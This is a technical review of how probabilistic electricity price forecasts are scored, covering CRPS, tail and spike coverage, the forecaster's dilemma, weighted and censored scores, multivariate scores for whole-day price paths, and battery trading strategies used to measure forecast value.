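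Lipiecki and Weron's results allow a better check of whether leaked prices helped, because two of their models are the same size but differ in their pretraining data. Chronos-2 was trained on both real and synthetic series, and Chronos-2-synth only on synthetic ones. If leaked prices were a major advantage, Chronos-2 should be clearly ahead, but Chronos-2-synth has the lower CRPS in Germany and Poland, and Chronos-2 leads only in Spain, by 2%. Lettner and colleagues note that the original Chronos models' training data included one set of electricity prices, from Spain. If Chronos-2 inherited that dataset, it might explain the lead there, but a 2% gap could also be chance.

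TabPFN was pretrained on synthetic data, so leaked prices can't explain its lead. But TabPFN-3 came out in May 2026, after the test period ended, so nobody could have used it to bid in these auctions. The results show how well today's model would have forecast past prices. The cleanest test is to record each forecast before the auction, as the live platform TS-Arena does for time-series models.

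## Do average scores hide failures during price spikes?

Price spikes have little effect on a yearly average score because they are rare. In Britain in 2025, prices exceeded 200 GBP/MWh in 52 of 8,759 hours, or 0.6%. Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested whether forecasters with similar average scores also perform similarly in those hours.

### A year of British prices

They compared seven forecasters on all of 2025. The simplest uses the past year's prices for the same delivery hour as its distribution. The neural network is an LSTM, which processes the hours of the day one at a time, in order. The quantile regression forest has 500 decision trees, each of which sorts past hours into small groups with similar inputs. To forecast a new hour, the forest finds that hour's group in each tree and combines the past prices in those groups into a distribution. The last two forecasters use QRA to combine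 the others' quantiles. Widths and coverage in the table are for 90% intervals.

| Model | CRPS (GBP/MWh) | Average width (GBP/MWh) | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, prices above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices | 15.55 | 92.7 | 86.4% | 0% |
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 36.8 | 82.3% | 8% |
| LEAR with QRA | 6.52 | 37.4 | 89.3% | 6% |
| Forest | 5.85 | 36.6 | 91.7% | 71% |
| Neural network | 5.59 | 32.5 | 89.5% | 12% |
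| QRA of network and forest | 5.23 | 32.8 | 89.3% | 65% |
| QRA of network, forest and LEAR | 5.14 | 32.8 | 90.0% | 65% |

The network's CRPS is 4.4% lower than the forest's, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.19 in a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test). Both models' reliability curves are close to the diagonal. Yet the network's intervals contained only 6 of the 52 prices above 200 GBP/MWh, while the forest's contained 37.

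Agrawal and O'Sullivan conclude that average scores gave no information about reliability in the tails. That conclusion is too strong, because the three models with the worst CRPS covered almost none of the spikes, while the model with the best CRPS covered 65%. The network is the exception. It missed nearly all the spikes, but a trader choosing between it and the forest on CRPS alone would have picked the network.

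### How little the tails count

The CRPS in this study is a weighted sum of pinball losses at eleven quantile levels. The weights are 0.05 for the levels 0.05 and 0.95, 0.15 for 0.10 and 0.90, and 0.20 for each of the seven levels in between. At the 0.95 level, the forest has a loss of 1.22 and the network 1.39. This difference lowers the forest's CRPS by less than 0.01 GBP/MWh relative to the network's. The network's smaller losses at the seven central levels lower its CRPS by 0.28 GBP/MWh relative to the forest's.

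A finer grid of quantiles includes more of the tails but still gives them little weight. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) compares two forecasts of French electricity demand at all 99 percentiles. Both are normal distributions with the same mean, but the standard deviation of the second also depends on the season, holidays, temperature and cloud cover. The second forecast's CRPS was only 1.2% lower, at 281 megawatts instead of 285, but its pinball loss was 14% lower at the 0.01 quantile and 11% lower at the 0.99 quantile.

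The expected pinball loss of a correct normal forecast is about 15 times as large at the median as at the 0.01 quantile. The 0.01 quantile therefore contributes only about 0.1% of the CRPS, and a 14% improvement there would lower the CRPS by about 0.01%. De Vilmarest and colleagues call this under-representation of extreme quantiles the main drawback of the CRPS. For a grid operator that keeps reserves for unusually high demand, the loss at the 0.99 quantile may matter more than the CRPS.

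### Why the forest covered more spikes

Agrawal and O'Sullivan attribute the difference to how the two models produce their upper quantiles. The forest reuses past prices. If at least 5% of the weight in its combined groups falls on hours with prices above 200, its 0.95 quantile will also be above 200. However, it can't forecast a price above the highest in its training window. The network learns a smooth relationship between inputs and quantiles from two years of data with few extreme prices. Only 30 hours in 2024 had prices above 200. Where examples are this scarce, the network's upper quantiles tend to fall back towards ordinary levels.

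The two models also rely on different inputs. When Agrawal and O'Sullivan refitted them without wind forecasts, the average pinball loss rose by 38% for the forest and 19% for the network. Removing gas prices raised it by 2% for the forest and 20% for the network. This fits the idea that the forest identifies hours of tight supply, while the network tracks the general level of costs.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. The forest's 34 inputs included news of power plant outages, which the network did not receive. But inputs alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because linear quantile regression used nearly the same inputs as the forest and the same one-year window, yet covered only 8% of the prices above 200.

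### Adjusting the intervals or combining the models

Agrawal and O'Sullivan tried two ways of improving the network's intervals. The first was conformal prediction, which adjusts the bounds using past errors. With errors from the latest 60 days, overall coverage rose from 89.5% to 90.0%, but coverage of hours with prices above 200 GBP/MWh rose only from 12% to 19% (from 6 hours to 10). A version with fixed corrections, based on errors from late 2024, covered no additional hours above 200 GBP/MWh.

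Each day, the method applies one correction to all the lower bounds and another to all the upper bounds. The 60-day version widened the intervals by only 1.6 GBP/MWh on average, far too little to reach most spikes, and slightly worsened the interval score, from 51.2 to 51.7. Agrawal and O'Sullivan regard this as a structural limit of recalibration. It is a limit of using the same correction for every hour, but they did not test a conformal method whose margin grows with the expected error, such as Kath and Ziel's.

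QRA worked much better. Combining the network with the forest raised coverage above 200 from 12% to 65%, while the average width rose only from 32.5 to 32.8 GBP/MWh. The regressions typically gave the forest more weight in both tails and the network more weight in the centre, so the combined intervals widened mainly when the forest predicted a risk of extreme prices. Adding LEAR improved the centre of the distribution and lowered the CRPS from 5.23 to 5.14 but did not change coverage above 200.

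### Choosing hours by their outcome

Comparing the 12% and 71% with the nominal 90% would be unfair, because even a perfect forecaster's coverage is usually below 90% in hours chosen for their high prices.

Suppose every hour's price comes from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 80 GBP/MWh and a standard deviation of 40. A forecaster who knows this distribution issues the same 90% interval, from 14 to 146, every time. The interval contains 90% of all prices but none of those above 200. About 15.9% of prices are above 120 and 5% are above 146, so this perfect forecaster covers 10.9/15.9, or 69%, of the prices above 120.

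Better information raises this figure but usually not to 90%. If the true chance of a price above the threshold is e, a perfect forecaster covers none of the prices above it when e is below 5%, and (e − 0.05)/e of them when e is between 5% and 95%. That share is 50% when e is 10% and 75% when e is 20%, and it reaches 90% only when e is 50%. Nobody knows how predictable the British spikes of 2025 were, so the forest's 71% could be close to the best possible or well below it.

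A bad forecaster can also do well on this measure. If the forecaster in the example added 100 GBP/MWh to every quantile, the intervals would run from 114 to 246. They would contain about 99% of the prices above 200 but only 20% of all prices.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan chose their thresholds of 150 and 200 before looking at the 2025 results, which prevented them from picking a threshold that favoured one model. But even with thresholds fixed in advance, the perfect forecaster in the example looks bad, because the test selects hours by their actual price.

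### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem. If people judge forecasts only after extreme events, forecasters can look good by always predicting disaster, even when that isn't their honest forecast.

The simulation has 10,000 outcomes. Each is normally distributed with a variance of 2/3 around a mean μ, which itself has a variance of 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always reports the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The last column in the table includes only outcomes above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%.

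| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist has by far the worst score overall but the best score on the highest outcomes. A proper scoring rule therefore stops being proper if the researcher applies it only to cases selected by their outcome. If only hours with prices above 200 count, a forecaster scores best by taking the true distribution, deleting everything below 200, and scaling up the rest to 100%, because prices in those hours follow exactly that distribution. The forecaster would then claim in every hour that the price was certain to exceed 200.

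The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models' forecasts of US inflation using only the quarters with the highest inflation, about 10% of the total. All four models had a better CRPS when forecasting four quarters ahead than when forecasting the current quarter, so the scores on this subset are a poor measure of skill.

The dilemma is weaker when extremes are easy to predict. In the simulation, when μ accounts for most of the variation in outcomes, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the highest outcomes. Some electricity price spikes are fairly predictable from forecasts of demand and wind, so spike coverage is somewhat informative, but it can't be used alone to rank forecasters.

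### What a proper score shows

The pinball loss at the 0.95 quantile gives a fairer comparison. It evaluates the upper end of the interval over every hour, so raising the quantile too far increases the loss whenever the price stays low. The forest's loss of 1.22 is 12% lower than the network's 1.39, which supports the view that the forest's upper bounds were better. Both models have a loss of 1.17 at the 0.05 quantile, so the forest's lead in the interval score, 47.8 against 51.2, comes entirely from the upper bound.

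For other pairs of models, spike coverage and pinball loss give different rankings. The three-model QRA covered fewer prices above 200 than the forest (34 against 37), but its loss at the 0.95 quantile was lower, at 1.15. The network covered 87% of negative prices and the forest only 70%, but their losses at the 0.05 quantile were the same. Ranking the models by coverage in extreme hours would have been misleading in both cases.

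The forest's lead at the 0.95 quantile is still uncertain, because Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not test its significance. The difference of 0.17 GBP/MWh, averaged over the year, equals about 29 GBP/MWh in each of the 52 hours when the price was above 200 GBP/MWh, so those hours alone could account for it. High prices also tended to cluster, especially in January, so the 52 hours provide less evidence than 52 independent events would.

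Results from another market provide some support. Agrawal and O'Sullivan report that a quantile regression forest also had the lowest pinball loss from the 0.90 to the 0.975 quantile in a South Australian study, Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi's *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices in the Australian National Electricity Market* (2023). However, Cornell and colleagues replaced extreme spikes in the training data with the latest ordinary price, which improved most models' forecasts between the 0.10 and 0.95 quantiles. The forest's success there is therefore probably not due only to retaining the most extreme prices from its training data. The study deliberately did not try to forecast extreme spikes, so good scores at those quantiles are little evidence about the risk of a price in the thousands of dollars.

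### Grouping hours by what was known

To check coverage in risky hours, a researcher can select them using information available before the auction. Suppose supply looks tight in 100 hours, and the correct forecast for each is a normal distribution with a mean of 180 GBP/MWh and a standard deviation of 30. The 90% interval runs from 131 to 229. On average, it contains 90 of the 100 prices, so 90% is the right target for this group. About 25 of the prices will exceed 200, and the interval will contain only about 20 of those, or 80%, even though the forecast is correct.

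For Britain, hours with a high forecast residual load (demand less wind and solar output) would be a natural choice. Agrawal and O'Sullivan could have compared the models' coverage in all such hours of 2025, but they report coverage grouped only by the actual price.

Researchers can also group cases by forecast and compare each group's average outcome with its forecast, as Tichy (2023) recommends in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. In Tichy's supermarket example, if a shop sells none of an item on a given day, any positive forecast of average sales was too high, so a researcher who looks only at unsold items will always find overforecasting. But all the items with a forecast of five sales, taken together, should sell five on average.

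Steinbakk and colleagues evaluated forecasts of the probability that a Nord Pool price would exceed 50 EUR/MWh, which happened in only 1.14% of hours. They compared a method based on supply and demand curves with one that adds past errors to a point forecast. Over all hours, the two seemed equally reliable. Among forecasts that gave such a price more than a 10% chance, the probabilities from the supply and demand curves were much closer to the observed frequencies. This difference hardly showed in the scores. The supply and demand method's CRPS was only 5% lower, and its pinball loss at the 0.90 quantile was lower but not significantly so.

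This check can't detect every failure. A model that never gives a spike more than a 10% chance has no forecasts in the group, even if it misses every spike. The Brier score for the same event, averaged over all hours, would count those misses.

### Weighting the CRPS towards high prices

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, concentrates on part of the price range without selecting hours by their outcome:

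twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

This score differs from the ordinary CRPS only in the weight w(x), which depends on the threshold x and not on the observed price y. If w(x) is 1 from 200 upwards and 0 below, the score adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above 200. Each Brier score is proper, so the total is too. An hour with a price of 80 still counts, because the score penalises a forecast that gave too much probability to prices above 200.

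For example, suppose the price has a 10% chance of being 300 GBP/MWh and otherwise stays below 200. Three forecasters give different probabilities for the spike:

| Forecast probability of 300 | Score without a spike | Score with a spike | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% (correct) | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 90 |

A researcher who looked only at hours with a spike would prefer a forecaster who always predicts one, but the honest forecaster has the lowest expected score over all hours. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecaster also has the lowest threshold-weighted CRPS (0.018), followed by the unconditional forecaster (0.019) and the extremist (0.575).

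A very high threshold makes the score unreliable in a finite sample. If no price in the test period exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave such high prices the least probability gets the best score, even if those prices were a real possibility. Lerch and colleagues simulated this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rose, the Diebold-Mariano test increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too thin. In the British data, 52 prices exceed 200 GBP/MWh, but almost none exceed 600.

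This score also requires the forecasts to describe the tail. Agrawal and O'Sullivan forecast quantiles only up to 0.95, so to calculate the score they would need to add higher ones, such as 0.99 and 0.995, or make an assumption about the tail.

### Localised scores

De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give a general way to restrict a score to a region of interest. They treat all prices outside the region as a single outcome, keep the total probability of that outcome, and leave the forecast inside the region unchanged. They then apply the original scoring rule. Statisticians call this censoring. With the logarithmic score and a region above 200 GBP/MWh, the result is:

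- −ln f(y) if the price y is above 200
- −ln F(200) if the price is 200 or less

The score must account for the total probability that a forecast gives to prices above 200. Rescaling the part of the distribution above 200 to add up to 100%, and scoring only that part, would give the same score to a forecaster who gave a spike a 1% chance and one who gave it a 10% chance if their distributions above 200 had the same shape. Under the censored logarithmic score, if the true chance is 10%, the forecaster who said 1% has an expected score about 0.14 higher than the one who said 10%, which is worse.

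De Punder and colleagues prove that a censored score is strictly locally proper if the original score is strictly proper for the censored distributions. This means a forecast gets the best expected score only if it matches the true distribution inside the region, and its shape outside the region has no effect.

For prices above a single threshold, the censored CRPS is the same as the threshold-weighted CRPS. The two differ for a band of prices, such as 100 to 200. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) explain in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* that the threshold-weighted CRPS then also depends on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability between prices below 100 and above 200. The censored CRPS removes this dependence by dividing that probability between the two ends of the band in a fixed proportion.

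De Punder and colleagues tested censored scores on forecasts of share returns, inflation and temperature, but not electricity prices. In each case, they started with six forecasting methods and eliminated those that were significantly worse than others. On average, 1.82 times as many methods remained with rescaled scores as with censored scores. When they added a separate score for the probability that the outcome falls in the region of interest, the ratio fell to between 1.18 and 1.32, so most of the censored scores' advantage came from keeping that probability.

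A localised score may not detect the better forecaster more often than an ordinary one. Lerch and colleagues found little benefit from weighting in their simulations, and the unweighted logarithmic score often did at least as well. When one of two fully specified forecasts is correct, the most powerful test uses the likelihood of all the data, including ordinary prices. De Punder and colleagues prove that when forecasts are specified only inside the region, the most powerful test uses the censored likelihood. A localised score is therefore most useful to someone who is indifferent to errors elsewhere, such as the seller of an insurance contract that pays out only when the price exceeds 200. A retailer who buys power in every hour would do better to report the localised score alongside the ordinary CRPS.

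## How should a forecast of a whole day's prices be judged?

The scores described so far apply to one hour at a time. They are usually averaged over the day, but the average doesn't depend on how the forecast relates prices in different hours. A forecaster can get every hourly distribution right and still get the joint distribution of the day's prices wrong.

### The gap between two hours

Suppose a battery owner plans to buy 1 MWh at midday and sell it in the evening. The midday and evening prices are normally distributed with means of 60 and 90 EUR/MWh, and each has a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh. Their correlation ρ is 0.8, because a windy or cloudy day affects both. A forecaster predicts both hourly distributions correctly but treats the hours as independent.

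The battery's gain, ignoring energy losses, is the evening price minus the midday price. Its variance is:

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

For the sum of the two prices, the last term has a plus sign. A gas plant that has to run in both hours or neither depends on that sum. Suppose it needs an average price of 100 EUR/MWh to cover its costs.

| | Truth (correlation 0.8) | Forecast (independent hours) |
|---|---|---|
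| Standard deviation of the battery's gain (EUR) | 12.6 | 28.3 |
| Chance that the battery loses money | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Chance that the plant covers its costs | 9.4% | 3.9% |

The forecaster makes the battery look much riskier than it is and the plant much less likely to run. Yet the CRPS, the coverage and the PIT histogram for each hour are the same as for a perfect forecast. The battery's expected gain is also right, at 30 EUR, so the mistake matters only to a battery owner who cares about risk or can still cancel the trade.

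### Three scores for a whole day

Let y be the list of observed prices for a day, and let X and X′ be two independent paths drawn from the forecast. The energy score is:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

The distance ‖X − y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared hourly differences. For a single hour, the energy score is the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper for the joint distribution of the day's prices. However, most of the distance between two paths comes from the sizes of the hourly errors, so a mistake about the dependence between hours often changes the score only slightly.

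Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to focus on the differences between hours:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)², summed over all pairs of hours i and j

The weights wᵢⱼ are usually equal, and the order p is usually 0.5 or 1. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because adding 50 EUR/MWh to every hour of every path changes neither the differences nor the score. It can also miss errors in dependence. If one hour is always more expensive than another, the expected difference at order 1 is the difference between the two means, whatever the correlation.

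The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

DSS = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Apart from constants, this is the logarithmic score of a multivariate normal distribution. It is proper, but every forecast with the right means, variances and correlations gets the same expected score, even if it has the wrong skewness or leaves out price spikes. It also requires more simulated paths than delivery periods, since otherwise Σ has no inverse. Ninety paths are enough for 24 hourly prices but not for 96 quarter-hourly ones.

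In the two-hour example, these are the expected scores:

| Score | Correct forecast | Independent hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, average of the two hours | 11.28 | 11.28 | 0% |
| Energy score | 16.86 | 17.36 | 2.9% |
| Variogram score, order 1 | 155.5 | 172.5 | 10.9% |
| Dawid-Sebastiani score | 12.96 | 13.98 | 7.9% |

### Seven models of German prices

Hirsch and Ziel compared these scores on German day-ahead prices from 27 December 2018 to the end of 2023. They tested seven models, each of which produces paths of 24 prices:

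- **Climatology** draws past days at random.
- **The naive model** takes the prices from a week earlier and adds past errors.
- **Two versions of LEAR** differ in their errors. One adds the errors of whole past days and the other draws them from a multivariate normal distribution.
- **Three versions of a distributional regression** give each hour a Student's t distribution. Its centre depends on past prices and on how the forecast residual load interacts with fuel and carbon costs.

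The three versions of the regression differ only in how they link the hours. The first treats them as independent. The second uses a Gaussian copula. It converts each past price to its PIT value and then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and uses these values to estimate the correlations between hours. The third estimates separate correlations for each weekday. Hirsch and Ziel rearranged the same simulated hourly prices for all three versions, so each hour's distribution is the same in all of them.

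| Model | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score (order 0.5) | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 56.32 | 291.1 | 9.07 | 176.8 |
| Naive | 29.24 | 160.6 | 5.42 | 204.9 |
| LEAR with past errors | 13.53 | 79.2 | 3.02 | 180.6 |
| Regression, independent hours | 10.77 | 65.03 | 3.27 | 150.6 |
| Regression, one set of correlations | 10.77 | 62.73 | 2.60 | 116.3 |
| Regression, correlations by weekday | 10.77 | 62.72 | 2.59 | 116.6 |

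LEAR with normal errors did slightly better than the other LEAR version on CRPS (13.22) and the energy score (77.3).

Adding dependence leaves the CRPS at 10.769 but improves the energy score by 3.5%, the variogram score by 21% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by 23%. Separate correlations for each weekday make almost no further difference.

The scores also disagree about some of the other models. The variogram score ranks LEAR with past errors above the regression with independent hours, and the energy score reverses that order. LEAR's paths contain the errors of whole days, which preserves the link between hours, while the regression has much better hourly distributions. LEAR has a worse Dawid-Sebastiani score than climatology, although its CRPS is only a quarter of climatology's, probably because the Dawid-Sebastiani score divides squared errors by the forecast variance. Intervals that were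 far too narrow during the 2022 energy crisis would therefore have raised it enormously.

Hirsch and Ziel also scored the probability that each hour would be the most expensive of the day, which matters to a battery owner choosing when to sell. Adding dependence between hours improved the Brier score from 0.69 to 0.64, compared with 0.86 for climatology.

### Does a larger percentage change make a better score?

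Percentage changes in different scores are not comparable, so the energy score's small change does not support Hirsch and Ziel's suggestion that it may be less sensitive to dependence than the other scores. Changing the unit from EUR/MWh to cents per kilowatt-hour, for example, divides every price by 10 and lowers the Dawid-Sebastiani score for 24 hours by 48 × ln 10, or about 110.5. The two scores of 150.6 and 116.3 become 40.1 and 5.8, so the same improvement is 86% instead of 23%.

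A score should be judged by whether it can separate two forecasters in a Diebold-Mariano test. In the two-hour example, the energy score differs by 0.50 on average, with a daily standard deviation of about 0.71, so the expected test statistic over 100 independent days is about 7.0. It is 6.4 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score and only 1.7 for the variogram score, which is not significant. The energy score separates the two forecasts best, even though it has the smallest percentage change of the three.

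This ranking is specific to the example. If both hours had the same mean price, the variogram score would rise by 268% for the independent forecast, and its statistic would be about 8.2. The variogram score is therefore much better at detecting missing dependence between neighbouring hours with similar prices than between midday and evening.

Researchers have disagreed for over a decade about how well the energy score detects errors in dependence. Pinson and Tastu tested it in 2013 on pairs of normally distributed variables and concluded that it could not distinguish well between different correlations. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, re-examined that study and objected that the change in a score's value is not very informative by itself. They recommend the Diebold-Mariano test, and in their simulations the energy score did comparatively well, even at detecting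 errors in dependence.

In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. They simulated outcomes from a known distribution and gave each forecast one fault, just large enough for the logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time from 30 observations. The table shows how often other scores detected some of the faults, averaged over problems of different sizes. An uninformative score would still appear to detect a fault 5% of the time.

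| Fault in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Positive correlation between all variables missing | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlation within separate pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Wrong skewness | 26% | 9% | 8% | 7% |

No score reliably detected every fault. The Dawid-Sebastiani score was best at detecting missing correlations, but the simulated data in those cases were normally distributed, which favours that score. The variogram score was worst at detecting errors in the means, as one would expect from its formula.

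These faults were deliberately hard to detect. Marcotte and colleagues also tested a larger one, removing all dependence from the forecast in a model fitted to the output of many solar plants. The energy and variogram scores detected this fault every time, again from 30 observations, while the CRPS did no better than chance. The energy score may therefore be too weak to detect small errors in short tests, but adequate to detect a forecast that ignores dependence altogether in an electricity study covering several years.

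Another difficulty with the variogram score is that someone must choose its order. Alexander and colleagues, in a 2024 study of how well these scores discriminate, favour 0.5 for fairly accurate forecasts and 1 for moderately accurate ones. A researcher who doesn't yet know how accurate the forecasts are could report the score at both orders.

Ziel and Berk propose scoring the hourly distributions and the dependence between hours separately, then multiplying the two scores. The first is the average of an hourly score such as the CRPS. The second applies a score such as the energy score to the copula, which describes the dependence after each price is replaced by its PIT value. The product is strictly proper if both scores are and the prices have continuous distributions. However, the PIT values should come from the true hourly distributions, which are unknown. If the researcher uses each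 forecaster's own distributions instead, a forecaster whose distributions are too wide can get a better copula score than a perfect forecaster. Ziel and Berk therefore rank each hour's PIT values over the whole test period and use the ranks to make them uniform.

### Building paths from past errors

Grothe, Kächele and Krüger (2022), in *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, provide evidence from five electricity markets. They used LEAR point forecasts and a method from weather forecasting called the Schaake shuffle:

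1. For each hour, use past errors to turn the point forecast into 90 possible prices.
2. Take 90 past days and rank the errors for each hour from lowest to highest.
3. Build one path from each past day. If that day's error ranked fifth at 08:00 and ninth at 09:00, the path gets the fifth-lowest of the possible prices for 08:00 and the ninth-lowest for 09:00.

If errors in neighbouring hours tended to be high together, the simulated prices will be too. For comparison, Grothe and colleagues also combined the same hourly prices as if the hours were independent. A third version used the shuffle's principle with normal distributions and a Gaussian copula. These are the energy scores over two years in each market:

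| Market | Past errors, shuffled | Past errors, independent hours | Normal distributions, Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19.84 | 20.40 | 21.14 |
| France | 22.55 | 23.09 | 23.58 |
| Belgium | 35.13 | 36.42 | 38.64 |
| Nord Pool | 9.73 | 10.18 | 10.44 |
| PJM (eastern United States) | 14.59 | 15.13 | 15.32 |

The shuffle lowered the energy score by only 2% to 4%, but the improvement was significant in every market (p < 0.001). This supports Ziel and Berk's point that a small change can still be easy to detect.

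The last two columns are less reassuring, because in all five markets the energy score ranks independent hours with good hourly distributions above linked hours with worse ones. Grothe and colleagues also show how badly the assumption of independence can fail. They calculated the daily cost of electricity for a typical German business customer, weighting each hour's price by a standard consumption profile. With the same hourly distributions, intervals with a nominal level of 93.3% covered 93.3% of these daily costs with the shuffle but only 54.8% with independent hours. A retailer with a fixed-price contract that assumed independence would have seen the cost fall outside its interval on almost half of all days.

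### Rank histograms for paths

A rank histogram can show this fault without reference to a particular customer. The difficulty is that whole paths have no natural order from low to high. The average rank histogram solves this by giving each path a single number:

1. For each hour, rank the observed price together with the simulated ones.
2. Average the 24 ranks of the observed day, and do the same for each simulated path.
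3. Find the position of the observed day's average among those of the simulated paths.

The histogram of these positions should be roughly flat, as for a single hour. If the forecast has 99 paths with independent hours, high and low ranks largely cancel within each path, and nearly all the averages fall between about 38 and 62. Real prices tend to be high or low all day, so the observed average is often outside that range, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the hours within each path depend too strongly on one another, the histogram has a hump in the middle.

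Grothe and colleagues found clearly U-shaped histograms for all their German forecasts that treated the hours as independent, and only slight irregularities for the shuffled versions based on past errors. The version with normal distributions had a humped histogram. They call this underdispersion, but a hump normally means overdispersion, and most of that version's hourly histograms were humped too.

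A forecast can have a flat average rank histogram even if its joint distribution is wrong. If it is too high in the morning and too low in the evening, for example, the two errors can cancel in the average. A battery owner would learn more from a PIT histogram of the price difference between the two hours when the battery is likely to trade.

### When the scores disagree

In Germany's intraday market, traders can buy and sell power for a given hour until shortly before delivery. Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, forecast how the price for one delivery hour would move through ten short periods, from three hours to 30 minutes before delivery. Their neural network turns random noise and market data directly into price paths, and they trained it to minimise the energy score. The main rival added the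 error paths of past days to LEAR-type point forecasts. These are the results for delivery between 08:00 and 19:00 over 200 days in 2019:

| Method | Energy score | Variogram score (order 1) | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors | 10.18 | 34.06 | 38.43 |
| Neural network | 10.30 | 33.46 | 34.76 |

The network did worse than its rival on the score it was trained to minimise and better on the other two. Chen and colleagues conclude that it captured the dependence between periods better, while the rival had less bias. That is plausible, but the network's better Dawid-Sebastiani score could have other causes, because that score also depends on the means and variances. For the remaining hours of the day, the network also had a worse variogram score (30.43 against 29.98). Chen and colleagues describe most of the differences as minor.

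### Scoring the event that matters

When the scores disagree, a user with one decision to make can score the part of the forecast that matters for it. Vogler and Ziel (2021), in *Event-Based Evaluation of Electricity Price Ensemble Forecasts*, reduce each path to whether an event occurs, such as a run of six negative hourly prices that could cost German renewable producers their subsidy. If 30 out of 1,000 paths contain such a run, the forecast probability is 3%, and the researcher can evaluate it with the Brier score.

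Vogler and Ziel tested eight models on German prices in 2018 and 2019. The CRPS and the energy score led to the same conclusions about every pair of models, which they see as some support for averaging hourly scores. But all eight models simulated the hours jointly, so the comparison did not include the kind of forecast whose flaws hourly scores miss.

The models based on support vector regression did significantly better on both the CRPS and the energy score. But on the Brier score for the six-hour event, they were not significantly better than the models based on median regression.

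The event occurred on only 15 of the 730 days, and Brier scores differ little between models for such rare events. Vogler and Ziel therefore also used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen day with the event had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen day without it. An ordinary linear regression with past errors did best on this measure, although it had the worst Brier score of the six non-naive models. The measure ignores calibration, since halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A producer who only needs to know which days are most at risk could use it alone, but one who weighs the possible loss of subsidy against the cost of shutting down also needs calibrated probabilities.

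## Do better-scored forecasts earn more money?

A battery owner who doubts that any score reflects the decisions they face can calculate how much money each forecast would have made. In their 2022 review, Maciejowska and colleagues cite Murphy, who in 1993 distinguished a forecast's quality, which scores measure, from its value to the people who use it. Electricity researchers increasingly report value too, usually as trading profit, but they have no standard way to measure it.

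Hirsch and Ziel describe two opposing positions. The first is that people use forecasts to make money, so the best forecast is the one that earns the most. If the decision never changes, a company could even drop statistical scores and train its model directly to maximise profit. The second is that profit depends on one asset and one strategy, so a company that buys a larger battery next year may find that its best forecaster now performs poorly. A forecast with a good proper score should do reasonably well across many decisions, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

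### Trading a battery with limit orders

Most studies that measure the value of probabilistic price forecasts use some version of the same battery strategy. Hirsch and Ziel list seven, plus three by O'Connor and colleagues that use a variant. Lipiecki and Weron's version has a 1 MWh battery that loses 5% of the energy in charging and 5% in discharging, and each round trip costs 25 EUR in wear and other expenses. Every day, the trader follows these steps:

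1. Use the median forecasts to find the most profitable pair of hours, with the purchase before the sale. The predicted profit is 0.95 × (selling price) − (buying price)/0.95 − 25.
2. Do nothing if the predicted profit is negative.
3. Otherwise, choose a level, such as 90%, and take the prediction interval with that nominal level for each of the two hours. The upper end of the interval for the buying hour is the most the trader will pay. The lower end of the interval for the selling hour is the least the trader will accept.
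4. Submit the two orders as a pair. If both prices are within their limits, the trade goes ahead. If either price is not, neither order does.

Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 50 EUR/MWh at midday and 100 in the evening, and a standard deviation of 10 in both hours. The predicted profit is 17.4 EUR. At the 90% level, the trader will pay up to 66.4 at midday and accept as little as 83.6 in the evening. A trade at both limits would lose 15.6 EUR. At the 50% level, the limits are 56.7 and 93.3, and the worst possible trade still makes 3.9 EUR. A lower level is more cautious, but it rules out more trades.

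*Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) describes the original version in detail. In that version, the two orders are separate and the battery starts half full. If only the purchase goes through, the battery is full the next morning, and the trader has to sell the extra energy at whatever the price is then. If only the sale goes through, the trader has to buy in the same way. These forced trades add gains and losses that have little to do with the forecast of the day's best hours.

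### How a wrong forecast can earn more

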